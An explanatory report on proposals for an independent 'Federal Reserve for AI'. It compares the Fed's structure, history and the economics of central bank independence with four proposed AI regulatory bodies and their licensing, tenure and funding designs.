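# A "Federal Reserve for AI": proposals for an independent AI oversight body and how it would be designed

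## What is the Federal Reserve, and which of its features would be copied?

A "Federal Reserve for AI" is a proposed public body, led by experts, that would oversee the development and release of advanced artificial intelligence with some independence from elected politicians. It is named after the central bank of the United States, the Federal Reserve System or "Fed", which makes decisions that greatly affect voters without needing approval from the president or Congress. Proponents have called the AI body a commission, an authority or an agency; this report uses "AI board". Few of them have worked out the comparison in detail, and the Fed is unusual enough that copying it could mean several different things.

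### What the Fed does

The Fed's best-known job is monetary policy. A committee sets a target for the interest rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans, and the rates on mortgages and business loans tend to follow. When the committee raises the target, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Lowering the target has the opposite effect. These effects take time. In *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, Bernanke (2010) based the case for independence largely on this delay. He argued that a politician facing an election may want the boom now and leave the inflation for later.

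The Fed also supervises banks. Its examiners check whether a bank is sound and obeys the rules. Officials in Washington set examination policy, and staff at twelve regional Reserve Banks do the examining. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) describes a plan by Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, to group the work into five regions, each with one leader.

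The Fed also lends in emergencies. In a panic even a sound bank can fail, because its depositors all want their money at once and the bank has lent it out. The Fed can create money, so it can lend to such a bank, against collateral, when nobody else will. In 2008 its support extended well beyond banks. Menand, in *The Logic and Limits of the Federal Reserve Act*, lists $30 billion lent to support the securities dealer Bear Stearns, $123 billion committed to the insurer AIG, and half a trillion dollars for foreign central banks. In 2020, with authority from Congress, the Fed offered to buy up to $500 billion of debt from states and cities and set up a $600 billion lending programme for medium-sized businesses and nonprofits.

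### How it is built

The Board of Governors, a federal agency in Washington with seven members, is at the centre of the Federal Reserve. Under section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, the president appoints the governors to fourteen-year terms with the Senate's consent. A governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, and no governor may hold stock in a bank. One term ends every second January, so a president who serves four years can count on filling two of the seven seats, and fills more only if governors leave early. The Federal Reserve says this schedule is meant to insulate the Board from day-to-day political pressure.

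The president also picks one governor as chair, again with the Senate's consent, for a renewable four-year term. The chair has little formal power over the other six governors. Alan Greenspan, who held the post from 1987 to 2006, told Congress that his one statutory authority was "I run the meetings". Conti-Brown (2020) quotes the remark in *The Problem of Federal Reserve Governance*, which describes how chairs since the 1970s have come to dominate the institution despite this.

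A president may remove a Fed governor only "for cause". Lawyers call this for-cause protection and usually take it to allow dismissal for faults such as neglect of duty, but not over policy. An AI board might not be able to have this protection because the Supreme Court has recently rejected independent agencies in general and made an exception for the Fed, according to *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026).

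Congress does not appropriate money for the Fed. The system funds itself, mainly from interest on the securities it holds, and the Board covers its costs with a levy on the Reserve Banks twice a year. Wilcox (2026), in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have For Cause Protection*, names freedom from appropriations, long overlapping terms and for-cause protection as the traditional pillars of Fed independence. Self-funding is the hardest of these to copy exactly, because an AI board would not hold a large stock of securities and would need another source of income.

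The private sector has a role in governing the twelve regional Reserve Banks, each of which has nine directors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Overview* of their boards, the commercial banks that belong to the system elect six directors, three to represent the member banks and three to represent the public. The Board of Governors appoints the other three, also to represent the public. Copying this arrangement for AI would let the leading AI companies elect most of the directors of their own regulator's regional offices, which most people who admire the Fed presumably do not want.

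The governors and the Reserve Banks set interest rates together through the Federal Open Market Committee, or FOMC. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, seven of the committee's twelve votes go to the governors, one goes to the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four rotate each year among the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents. The Board therefore has a majority when all its seats are full. Wilcox warns that whoever controlled the Board might in time control all twelve votes, because Section 11(f) of the Act gives the Board the power to fire Reserve Bank presidents.

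### How it came to be built that way

This structure came out of political conflict rather than a design from first principles. After a severe financial panic in 1907, Republicans in Congress proposed a central institution in New York with 46 directors, 42 of them chosen by the banks. Democrats wanted independent regional banks, also with leaders chosen by bankers. Conti-Brown (2015), in *The Twelve Federal Reserve Banks*, argues that the election of 1912 shaped the result more than the panic did, because it made Woodrow Wilson president and gave the Democrats full control of Congress. Wilson insisted on a public board above the regional banks. When a group of bankers came to object, he asked them to name a civilised country with "important government boards of control on which private interests are represented". Conti-Brown notes that almost any country with a central bank would have been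 a correct answer.

The compromise, the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, set up regional Reserve Banks under boards that the bankers largely chose. Over them it put a Federal Reserve Board of presidential appointees, chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Board was hardly independent by present standards. It was also unclear who was in charge, and Conti-Brown blames the resulting turf battles for policy uncertainty that contributed to the Great Depression. In the Banking Act of 1935, Congress took the Treasury secretary off the Board and gave the governors their majority on the FOMC. It also lengthened the governors' terms to fourteen years. The terms had been ten years until 1933 and twelve after that, according to the statutory notes on GovInfo.

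Even then the Fed did not keep control of interest rates for long. According to Romero's *The Treasury-Fed Accord*, it agreed in April 1942, at the Treasury's request, to hold the rate on short-term government bills at 0.375 percent. It also capped the rate on long-term government bonds at 2.5 percent. Both measures were meant to let the government borrow cheaply for the war. To hold rates down, the Fed had to buy whatever government debt other investors would not take at those rates, and it paid with newly created money. After the war, prices rose 17.6 percent in the year to June 1947. President Truman still wanted low rates, especially once the Korean War began.

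By February 1951 inflation was running at an annualised 21 percent, though Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important* puts the increase over a full year at just above 8 percent. Truman called the whole FOMC to the White House and announced afterwards that it had pledged its support, which it had not. Marriner Eccles, a governor and former chairman, released the committee's own account of the meeting without consulting his colleagues, and the Fed told the Treasury that it would no longer maintain the existing situation. In March the two sides reached the agreement now known as the Accord, and after a short transition the Fed was free to set interest rates.

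An AI board could have the same statutory protections as the Fed and still spend its first decade doing as it was told. Throughout the nine years of the wartime arrangement, the Fed's governors had fourteen-year terms and protection from dismissal, but the Treasury got the interest rates it wanted. The Fed won its independence in a public quarrel, when high inflation had given it a strong argument.

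### Independence about what?

Economists distinguish two kinds of central bank independence, following Debelle and Fischer's 1994 paper *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*. A central bank has goal independence when it can set its own final goals, such as putting steady output ahead of steady prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose how to reach its goals, whoever set them. The paper's example was the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which chose its own methods but had its goals fixed precisely by a contract with the government. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence.

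The Fed has instrument independence, which means that it chooses the tools for pursuing goals set by Congress. In 1977, Congress gave the Fed its present mandate (the goals an agency must pursue by law) of maximum employment and stable prices. The Boston Fed calls the goals the "what" and the tools the "how", and claims independence only over the how.

In practice, the line between setting goals and choosing how to meet them is less clear. The Fed's two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, can conflict, and its mandate does not rank them. When the FOMC decides how much unemployment to risk to bring inflation down, it is partly making a choice about goals. An AI board told to secure both safety and innovation would face the same problem, and it would be harder because no monthly statistic measures either one.

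### Four things the comparison could mean

Three terms from AI policy help in applying these features to AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones appear. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially whether it is dangerous, such as whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an amount of computing used in training above which a model falls under a rule. Computing is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to evaluate. *A Federal AI Authority*, by the congressional candidate Poulos, proposes requiring approval before release for models above a set level of either computing power or capability.

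An AI board doesn't have to do everything the Fed does. Politics did much to shape the Fed's own combination of jobs. In 2010 the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that would have cut the number of institutions the Fed supervises from more than 5,000 to 23. The Reserve Bank presidents campaigned against the bill, as Conti-Brown describes, and the Senate voted 90 to 9 to restore the Fed's full role. People who ask for a Federal Reserve for AI might want any one of four things, each of which needs a different design.

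The plainest feature to copy is the Fed's insulation from politics, which comes from its members' terms of office, their protection from dismissal and its separate income. Lumiere (2026), in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, copies these almost exactly, proposing a self-funded commission of seven members who serve fourteen years. These rules govern who can put pressure on the members, but leave open what the members would do. A commission with the same rules could publish non-binding advice or, as Lumiere wants, certify every frontier model in the country.

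Another possibility is a single lever that sets the pace of a whole activity, as the interest rate does for borrowing. For AI, the lever might be a ceiling on the computing that any developer may use in training, which the board would raise or lower as evidence came in. This is the most attractive part of the comparison, but also the weakest. The Fed supplies the money that banks use to settle with one another, so it can move interest rates without inspecting anyone. An AI board would have no such supply to control, so it would have to give companies orders and then check whether they complied. Mistakes would also be harder to undo. The FOMC meets eight times a year and can reverse a rate rise at the next meeting, but no board can recall the copies of a model once a developer has let the public download it.

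A proposal might also copy the Fed's practice of placing supervisors inside firms. The largest American banks have teams of federal examiners assigned to them year-round. The AI counterpart would be public officials working inside AI companies, with access to unreleased frontier models and the right to run their own evaluations. This design depends on legal access, staff with the technical skill to use it, and some defence against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. It depends much less on central-bank independence. Bernanke held that the Fed should have no more independence as a supervisor than any other agency doing the same work, and Conti-Brown, in a passage that Menand quotes, finds no theory that justifies insulating bank supervision from politics. Access also doesn't guarantee action. According to 杨, in *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*,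 a Chinese-language report on the Bowman plan, an independent review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed examiners had spotted the risks but moved slowly. Bowman partly blamed committees in which nobody had to take responsibility for a decision.

Last, a "Federal Reserve for AI" may mean a body that protects the whole system in a crisis. Economists use the term macroprudential oversight for supervision that aims to keep a whole system stable, not only each firm sound. AI could plausibly pose a system-wide risk too, if thousands of businesses rely on the same few models and one flaw hits them all at once. But the Fed's emergency power works because a financial panic is a shortage of money, and the Fed can create money. An AI board could not fix a stolen model, or one that misbehaves for every customer on the same day, by supplying more of something. It would need other powers,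 such as the right to suspend a model within hours or to make rival companies share what they know about an attack. It would also need to share this work with other bodies. When Congress rewrote financial law in 2010, it made a new body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, responsible for monitoring system-wide risk and did not leave the task to the Fed alone.

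## Who has proposed such a body for AI, and what did they propose?

The phrase "Federal Reserve for AI" was in public use by June 2023, when the American business-news radio programme Marketplace used it in the headline *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023). The guest was Ian Bremmer, founder and president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. In Marketplace's edited transcript, *Forget the U.S. and China — Big Tech is the next world power* (2023), the host, David Brancaccio, recalls the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's worry that no country ever had a "secretary of the future", and Bremmer answers that central bank governors already come close. He says they are experts who largely see a financial crisis the same way whatever country they come from, and who put the working of the system ahead of domestic politics. He wishes that countries would set up expert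 bodies for AI and climate change that could support "central bank governance-type cooperation globally". He does not use the phrase "Federal Reserve for AI" in the transcript or describe an agency.

Bremmer mainly admired a shared outlook across borders, and did not mention terms of office or protection from dismissal. His complaint about governments also differed from the usual argument for central bank independence. Bernanke worried that politicians have clear goals and want them met before the next election, whereas Bremmer worried that governments lacked the expertise to govern AI at all, so a few company bosses would make the important decisions for the next one to three years. A government can fix a lack of expertise by hiring experts, without making them independent.

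### A stability board for technology

Two months later, Bremmer made the idea more specific with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another AI company, Inflection AI. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) named their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential oversight in finance. It aimed to find and reduce risks to global stability without choking off innovation. They called for at least three new international arrangements: a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an arms-control regime centred on the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board.

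They modelled the stability board on the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators from around the world look for weak points in the financial system and coordinate a response. The AI board would pool expertise and deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial authorities deal with the largest banks. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

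This proposal follows the same line of thought as the radio interview, but the body it describes is not a Fed. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) names central banks, alongside the Financial Stability Board, as part of the model. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late*, from Bremmer's own media company, compares the board's work to financial authorities' use of monetary policy. That comparison is a stretch because the essay proposes nothing like an interest rate. The board's work would overlap with the Fed's in crisis management.

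The board would have little of the Fed's independence, because Bremmer and Suleyman wanted AI companies to take part when governments wrote the rules and wanted states to keep a final veto over policy. Its takedown power would go well beyond the powers of its model, the Financial Stability Board, which cannot order a bank to do anything. They did not work out who would sit on the board, for how long, or who would pay for it.

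### Older and neighbouring ideas

Calls for an expert AI agency are older than the comparison with central banks. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) cites a 2017 European Parliament resolution that asked for a European agency with technical, legal and ethical expertise. Stix also warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early design choices would constrain later policy.

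In December 2021, the economist Anton Korinek proposed an American version, an "AI Control Council", in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. The council would decide which systems to oversee, using measures such as computing power and the number of people a system reaches. It could order impact assessments, run its own audits and experiments, and impose remedies. Where a regulator already existed, as with self-driving cars, the council would only advise. Korinek took aviation and nuclear regulators as precedents. He considered how to attract scarce AI experts to the council, but did not discuss how long members would serve, how they could be removed or how the council would be funded.

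Some proposals draw on financial regulation but don't call for a public body modeled on the Fed. In July 2025 Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to India's prime minister, called for an independent AI regulator modeled on the country's securities regulator, SEBI, according to Business Today's *'SEBI for AI'* (2025). An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, uses the Fed as a model for AI companies' own corporate governance. It recommends that AI developers learn from independent agencies how to put safety first, as the companies' charters direct. This proposal involves no new public body, but it could work alongside an AI board.

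### Four American designs

Four proposals go further and describe a national body in some detail. They are a private draft, a page on a campaign website, an advocacy group's brief and a post on a law professor's newsletter, all slight documents compared with the powers they would create.

Fred Lumiere's private draft is the closest to a literal copy of the Fed. Lumiere dated it 15 April 2026, numbered it version 0.09 and offered it as a starting point for discussion with Congress. The proposed Federal AI Safety Commission is the last of five policies, after transparency reports, limits on manipulative design, privacy rules and a scheme to discourage mass layoffs at profitable companies. Besides the fourteen-year terms and separate income, the draft specifies that the seven commissioners could be removed only for cause. The Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one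 party. They would elect their own chair, which Lumiere calls a deliberate step beyond the Fed's independence. This is a large step, given how much Fed chairs have come to dominate their colleagues. An inspector general would report directly to Congress.

Lumiere argues that fourteen-year terms would prevent any single president from filling a majority of the seats. But one seat would open every two years, as at the Fed, so a president who serves eight years would fill four of the seven. The party limit would not prevent this, because it allows four members from the same party. Having nine members with eighteen-year terms would prevent it, as long as nobody left early.

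Besides certifying frontier models, the commission would monitor new capabilities and risks and publish its assessments. Lumiere does not specify the requirements for certification. His plan for foreign relations is more detailed. The commission would sign agreements directly with its counterparts abroad, as central banks do, so no treaty would be needed. The agencies would run evaluations together, recognise each other's results and exchange staff. This part of the draft comes closest to what Bremmer wanted in 2023.

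Jason Poulos, who ran for a House seat in Massachusetts, proposed a Federal AI Authority with a much wider remit, covering civil rights, consumer protection, elections, the environment, health, labour and market concentration. It would ban some uses of AI and impose strict duties on others. Developers would need its approval before releasing frontier models or high-risk systems in regulated fields. To get approval, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The authority could approve a model, attach conditions, require a gradual rollout or refuse. It could also suspend or recall a system already in use.

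Poulos would also give this far-reaching authority strong protection from political control. Its rules and enforcement decisions would bypass the White House and its budget office, and it could go to court on its own behalf. Registration fees would help fund it, along with a dedicated tax on developers, frontier computing power and data centres' use of energy and water. Any surplus would go to a public fund, which could pay for a universal basic income, for example. If the courts did not allow a ban on firing the authority's leaders without cause, Poulos would rely on the separate funding, staggered terms, binding standards for decisions and a parallel tier of state regulators.

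The broad remit Poulos proposes makes the body's independence from politics harder to justify. The Fed's freedom to set interest rates covers one kind of decision, and economists have a specific argument for it based on election timing. Poulos would give similar freedom to officials deciding how employers may use software to manage workers and whether landlords may use algorithms to set rents. These are ordinary political disputes, and it is hard to see why voters should have less say over them because they involve software.

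The advocacy group ControlAI bases its proposal on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The American version of the proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn the AI Safety Institute, which the US government set up within the Department of Commerce in 2023, into an independent regulator. Its model is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and would choose the chair. No party could hold more than half the seats plus one.

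Most of the brief concerns licences. A developer would need one to train any model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps used to measure computing work. That is a tenth of the level at which Lumiere would begin full transparency reports. Cloud providers and data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre running at that speed would take a little over three years to reach the training threshold, so the rule would apply to facilities far too small to train a licensable model quickly. A third licence would cover applications built on licensed models.

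ControlAI would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI, among other things. Another version of the brief, written for governments in general, would let national regulators withdraw licences, delete offending systems and prosecute developers. That version does not specify terms of office or a source of funding.

Independence seems to matter less to ControlAI than the licences do. In a footnote to its American brief, ControlAI concedes that Congress might keep the institute in the Department of Commerce or move it to another department, though it advises against the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. A separate AI Security Board, staffed by experts, would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. ControlAI provides rules on appointment and party balance for the commissioners, but does not explain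 who would appoint the board's members or who could dismiss them.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, published his proposal for an AI Regulatory Commission on 11 September 2026. It consists of sixteen short notes, which he calls "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". He compares the commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency, and mentions the Fed only as an exception in constitutional law. He prefers five members to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. In principle, he would make the commission independent to reduce political pressure, though he notes counterarguments.

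Sunstein is firmest that the commission should have the powers American regulators commonly have. It should be able to investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, make rules and impose fines, with courts able to review the rules and fines. It should also have explicit authority to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on the risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a classified version. He writes only that it "is not clear" whether the commission should license AI or whether AI companies should pay for it.

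In the table below, an empty cell means that the proposer left the matter open.

| Proposal | Members | Terms | Removal | Funding | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumiere | Seven, at most four from one party; they elect the chair | Fourteen years, staggered | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Fees on frontier developers | Certify models before release, monitor risks, enforce safety standards |
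| Poulos | | Fixed and staggered, length not given | Same grounds as Lumiere, if courts allow | Dedicated taxes and registration fees | Make rules, approve models before release, recall them, impose fines |
| ControlAI (American version) | Number not given; at most half plus one from one party; president picks the chair | Staggered, length not given | | Possibly fees on regulated companies | License training, data centres and applications; order shutdowns |
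| Sunstein | Five, with a chair | | For cause in principle, perhaps only as a president's public promise | | Investigate, require reports, make rules, impose fines, issue emergency orders |

### Where the designs disagree

The biggest disagreement is over whether a developer must ask permission, and when. ControlAI would require a licence before training begins. Lumiere and Poulos would let a company train a model without permission but require it before release. That would not cover a model that was dangerous while its developer was still using it internally, or one that was stolen before release. Sunstein's commission could work without requiring permission, by collecting reports, setting rules and stepping in when something looked wrong. It would need fewer staff and delay fewer products, but it would have to notice dangers itself, whereas the other three designs would require the company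 to come to the regulator.

They also mean different things by independence. Poulos would give the White House budget office no role in the authority's rules. Sunstein suggests that the commission might have to consult that office's director in some cases, along with the secretaries of defence and state. It might also generally have to weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules. Its members could be protected from dismissal over policy and still have to hear the administration's view before acting. ControlAI would let the president choose the chair, while Lumiere would not.

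None of the four proposals has a counterpart to the Fed's interest rate. The closest is the power to move a compute threshold, which ControlAI would give to its expert board and Lumiere to whichever body administered his reporting rules. Moving the threshold changes which developers must file a report or apply for a licence, but it does not directly set how much computing they may use, so it would be a weak way to control the pace of AI development. None of the four would station examiners permanently inside AI companies, as the Fed does at large banks, though ControlAI wants oversight during development and Poulos wants a power to audit. The proposals resemble the Fed mainly in their protection from politics, whether or not they took the idea from it.

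That protection has some support in Congress, where Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, called for an independent AI agency in June 2026. But by then a rival plan had more powerful backers. It would create a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds and government supervises. According to Lawfare, the idea went from an article in April to Google's policy framework in June, and then to a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis also worries about political control, but in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House would control.

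## Why make the body independent of elected politicians?

The economic case for taking interest rates away from politicians is that governments have trouble keeping their promises about inflation. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, then later find that a little inflation looks worth having. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out. A government could have the same trouble keeping a promise to block unsafe AI models. Whether it does, and whether independence would help, depends on details that are often missed when people compare AI oversight with the Fed.

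### Why governments break good promises

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to build there and announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses are up, the government's best option will be to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees. The government makes a sensible choice at each step but ends up with the result it wanted to avoid, so a law against building on the plain would have served it better.

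Inflation works in a similar way. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed a short example of Kydland and Prescott's into a full model. They wrote it in terms of unemployment, but it is easier to follow in terms of output:

y = y\* + b(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, y\* is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and prices. Inflation above what people expected raises output for a while, because firms can charge more while still paying the wages they agreed earlier. The number b measures how strong this effect is. The policymaker tries to keep the following loss as small as possible:

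L = ½π² + ½λ(y − y\* − k)²

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the harm from output falling short of a target. The target is k above the normal level of output because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than is efficient. The weight λ is how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation.

In an example with λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, and everything in percent, suppose the policymaker promises zero inflation and the public believes it. Keeping the promise gives a loss of 4. Breaking it with inflation of 1.33 percent raises output by the same amount and cuts the loss to about 2.7. But the public can work this out too. If people expect 1.33 percent, the policymaker's best choice becomes 1.78 percent, and if they expect 1.78, it becomes 1.93. This continues until people expect the inflation the policymaker will choose.

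Holding πᵉ fixed and setting the slope of the loss to zero gives π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0. In the end people expect the actual inflation rate, so π = πᵉ and inflation is λbk, or 2 percent. Output is at its normal level, the same as it would be with no inflation, but the loss is 6 instead of 4.

One remedy is to give the decision to someone who cares less about output than the public does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from such a "conservative" central banker. If the banker's weight on output, λ, is 0.1 instead of the public's 0.5, inflation falls to 0.4 percent. The loss, measured with the public's weight, is 4.08, almost as low as under a promise of zero inflation that everyone believes. This works only if the government doesn't interfere with the banker's decisions, so it is an argument for independence.

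The conservative banker, however, does less to protect output from economic shocks. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 3 percent. A policymaker who puts the same weight on inflation as the public does lets inflation rise by one percentage point, which limits the fall in output to 2 percent. The conservative banker allows only 0.27 points of extra inflation, and output falls by 2.73 percent. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

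Debelle and Fischer concluded that a central bank can be too independent. They also noted that Kydland and Prescott were arguing for a fixed rule, which needs only technicians to apply it, not an independent bank. Independence becomes useful when events are too varied for a rule written in advance. Even then, reputation is an alternative. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that a policymaker who deals repeatedly with the same public has some reason to keep its word, though less when it cares little about the future.

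This problem can arise even when politicians aren't short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott wrote that it is "not due to myopia", and the policymaker in their model takes the whole future into account. Bernanke's worry about elections is a separate argument. The difference hardly matters for interest rates, because both arguments favour an independent bank, but it matters a good deal for AI.

### How strong is the evidence from central banks?

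*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), the best-known study, compared sixteen industrialised countries. Those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little visible difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. The inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a Macmillan textbook chart of the data.

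Debelle and Fischer doubted that independent central banks achieved lower inflation without a loss of output. If independence makes a bank's promise to reduce inflation more credible, the bank should need a smaller recession to keep that promise. Germany's Bundesbank was the most admired independent bank of the time, yet in the early 1980s Germany lost output worth 3.56 percent of GDP for each percentage point taken off inflation, against 1.83 percent in the United States. Industrialised countries with more independent central banks also lost more output in recessions. The link between legal independence and low inflation disappeared when researchers added developing countries to the sample.

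The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation among sixteen rich countries could have another cause. A country whose people hate inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent bank. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen, then an economist at the New York Fed, argued that the cause was the financial industry, which dislikes inflation and lobbies against it. He built an index of how effective this opposition was likely to be in each country, based on its banking structure and politics, and applied it to seventeen industrialised countries from 1950 to 1989. The index predicted both independence and low inflation. When he controlled for the index, legal independence had no significant effect on inflation.

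Posen's index is rough, and the direction of causation is partly assumed. But the mechanism is plausible and fits the Fed's wartime deference to the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly objects that such studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation. It adds that the samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. A central bank that must defend a fixed rate has much less choice over inflation, whatever its statute allows.

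Newer work studies one country over time instead of comparing several. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton's administration had six. Most contact is innocent. A president may want advice in a recession, for example. Drechsel therefore identified political pressure in the data using late 1971, when Nixon was pressing Fed chairman Arthur Burns for easier money before the 1972 election.

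Drechsel finds that half as much political pressure on the Fed as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the following decade, with little sign of gains in output or employment. The method assumes that prices rise at first, since this is part of how it defines a pressure shock, but the size and persistence of the effect and the lack of a boom are findings. They hold when Drechsel adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. Pressure also raised expected inflation more than an ordinary rate cut did, as the theory would predict if the public notices when a president pressures the Fed.

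Drechsel's result is better evidence than the country comparisons that political interference does harm. It is weaker evidence on whether a statute can prevent that interference, because Burns had a statute protecting him and reportedly gave in. Posen's explanation is worrying for an AI board. Central banks had the support of a rich and organised industry that wanted low inflation, but the industry closest to an AI board would be the AI companies, which make money by releasing models. The board's natural allies would be businesses that suffer when a model goes wrong, such as banks that fear AI-assisted hacking, and they would have to care enough to defend it in a dispute with the White House.

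### A worked example for AI

Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* also finds this problem in bank regulation and taxation. For example, a government may promise never to rescue a reckless bank, then rescue it to avoid a panic. A finished AI model could put a government in much the same position.

This example uses invented numbers that don't appear in any proposal. A developer can spend 2 on a safety measure during training. Releasing the model is worth 10, but if the developer skipped the measure, release also causes 15 in harm, much of it after the next election. A short-sighted government counts only 40 percent of that harm, or 6. The government has announced that it will block any model whose developer skipped the measure.

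| Outcome | Full value | Value as the government counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes the measure and releases the model | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 |
| Developer skips the measure and releases the model | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Developer skips the measure and the government blocks release | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the developer skips the measure and presents the finished model. The government values release at 4 and blocking at 0, so it waives its rule. The developer foresees this, so it skips the measure and saves the 2. The public loses 5 instead of gaining 8.

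If a board that counts all the harm makes the decision instead, it compares −5 from releasing the unsafe model with 0 from blocking it, and blocks release. The developer foresees that too. It would get nothing if it skipped the measure and 8 if it took it, so it takes the measure and the board approves the model. The board never has to block a model as long as the developer is sure that it would block an unsafe one.

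The example makes the case for independence look simpler than it is. It assumes that the measure has to be taken during training, since otherwise the government could order it at the end. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the harm, that the measure removes all of it, and that the board can tell whether the developer took the measure. The developer keeps the gains from release and pays for none of the damage. If courts made it pay even a little more than 2, it would take the measure without a regulator. Finally, the example assumes that no foreign rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. If one were, blocking this model would prevent much less than 15 of harm.

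The most questionable assumption is that an independent board would count the harm in full. A fourteen-year term frees members from the next election, but it does not make them worry about accidents. They might also count only 40 percent of the harm, or want a job in the industry afterwards. Rogoff's remedy depended on choosing a central banker with particular views and then leaving that person alone, and job security provides only the second part.

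The government in this example allows the unsafe model only because it counts just 40 percent of the harm. If it counted more than two-thirds, it would block the model, since two-thirds of 15 is 10, the model's benefit. The problem here is therefore entirely short-sightedness, as in Bernanke's argument. Kydland and Prescott's deeper problem appears if the harm is 8 instead of 15. Releasing the unsafe model is then worth 2, which is better than nothing, so even a perfectly far-sighted government would allow it once it was built. Expecting this, the developer would skip the safety measure, and the public would get 2 instead of 8.

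A board that counted the harm accurately would do no better there, because it would face the same choice. It would need either a rule it could not waive or members who, like Rogoff's conservative banker, weighed harm at more than 1.25 times its true size. Such members would also block some models that the public would be right to want. If a model had benefits worth 10 and harm of 9 that no measure could remove, they would count the harm as more than 11 and block the model, despite its net gain of 1.

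A law that banned unsafe releases and allowed no waivers would handle both versions without an independent board. This is Debelle and Fischer's point about rules. But Congress would have to specify which safety measures count, and developers change how they train models faster than Congress changes laws. A board makes sense only if the list needs frequent revision by people who understand the measures.

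The government can still overrule the board. Posen quotes the economist Bennett McCallum's objection that a state that cannot bind itself cannot do so through a central bank either, because the bank is part of the state. In the example, the government expects to gain 4 by overruling the board. Independence works only if doing so would hurt the government by more than that, through lost votes, court challenges or embarrassment.

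### Do AI decisions pass the tests for delegation?

The model shows what an independent body might gain, but any agency would gain something from not answering to voters. Several writers have therefore tried to define which decisions a democracy should delegate. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that voters cannot remove unelected officials who fail, as they can politicians. He adds that courts cannot make up for this, because keeping an agency within the law does not make it democratic.

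In *Unelected Power*, Tucker accepts independence only if the legislature can state the agency's goal clearly and the public's wishes are fairly stable. Tucker (2018) devotes a chapter, *The Problem of Vague Objectives*, to agencies whose goals the legislature has not made clear. An AI board does badly on the first condition because there is no agreed measure of safe AI. On the second, voters are likely to remain opposed to models that help terrorists make a pathogen, but how much delay or lost income they would accept to reduce that risk is much less settled.

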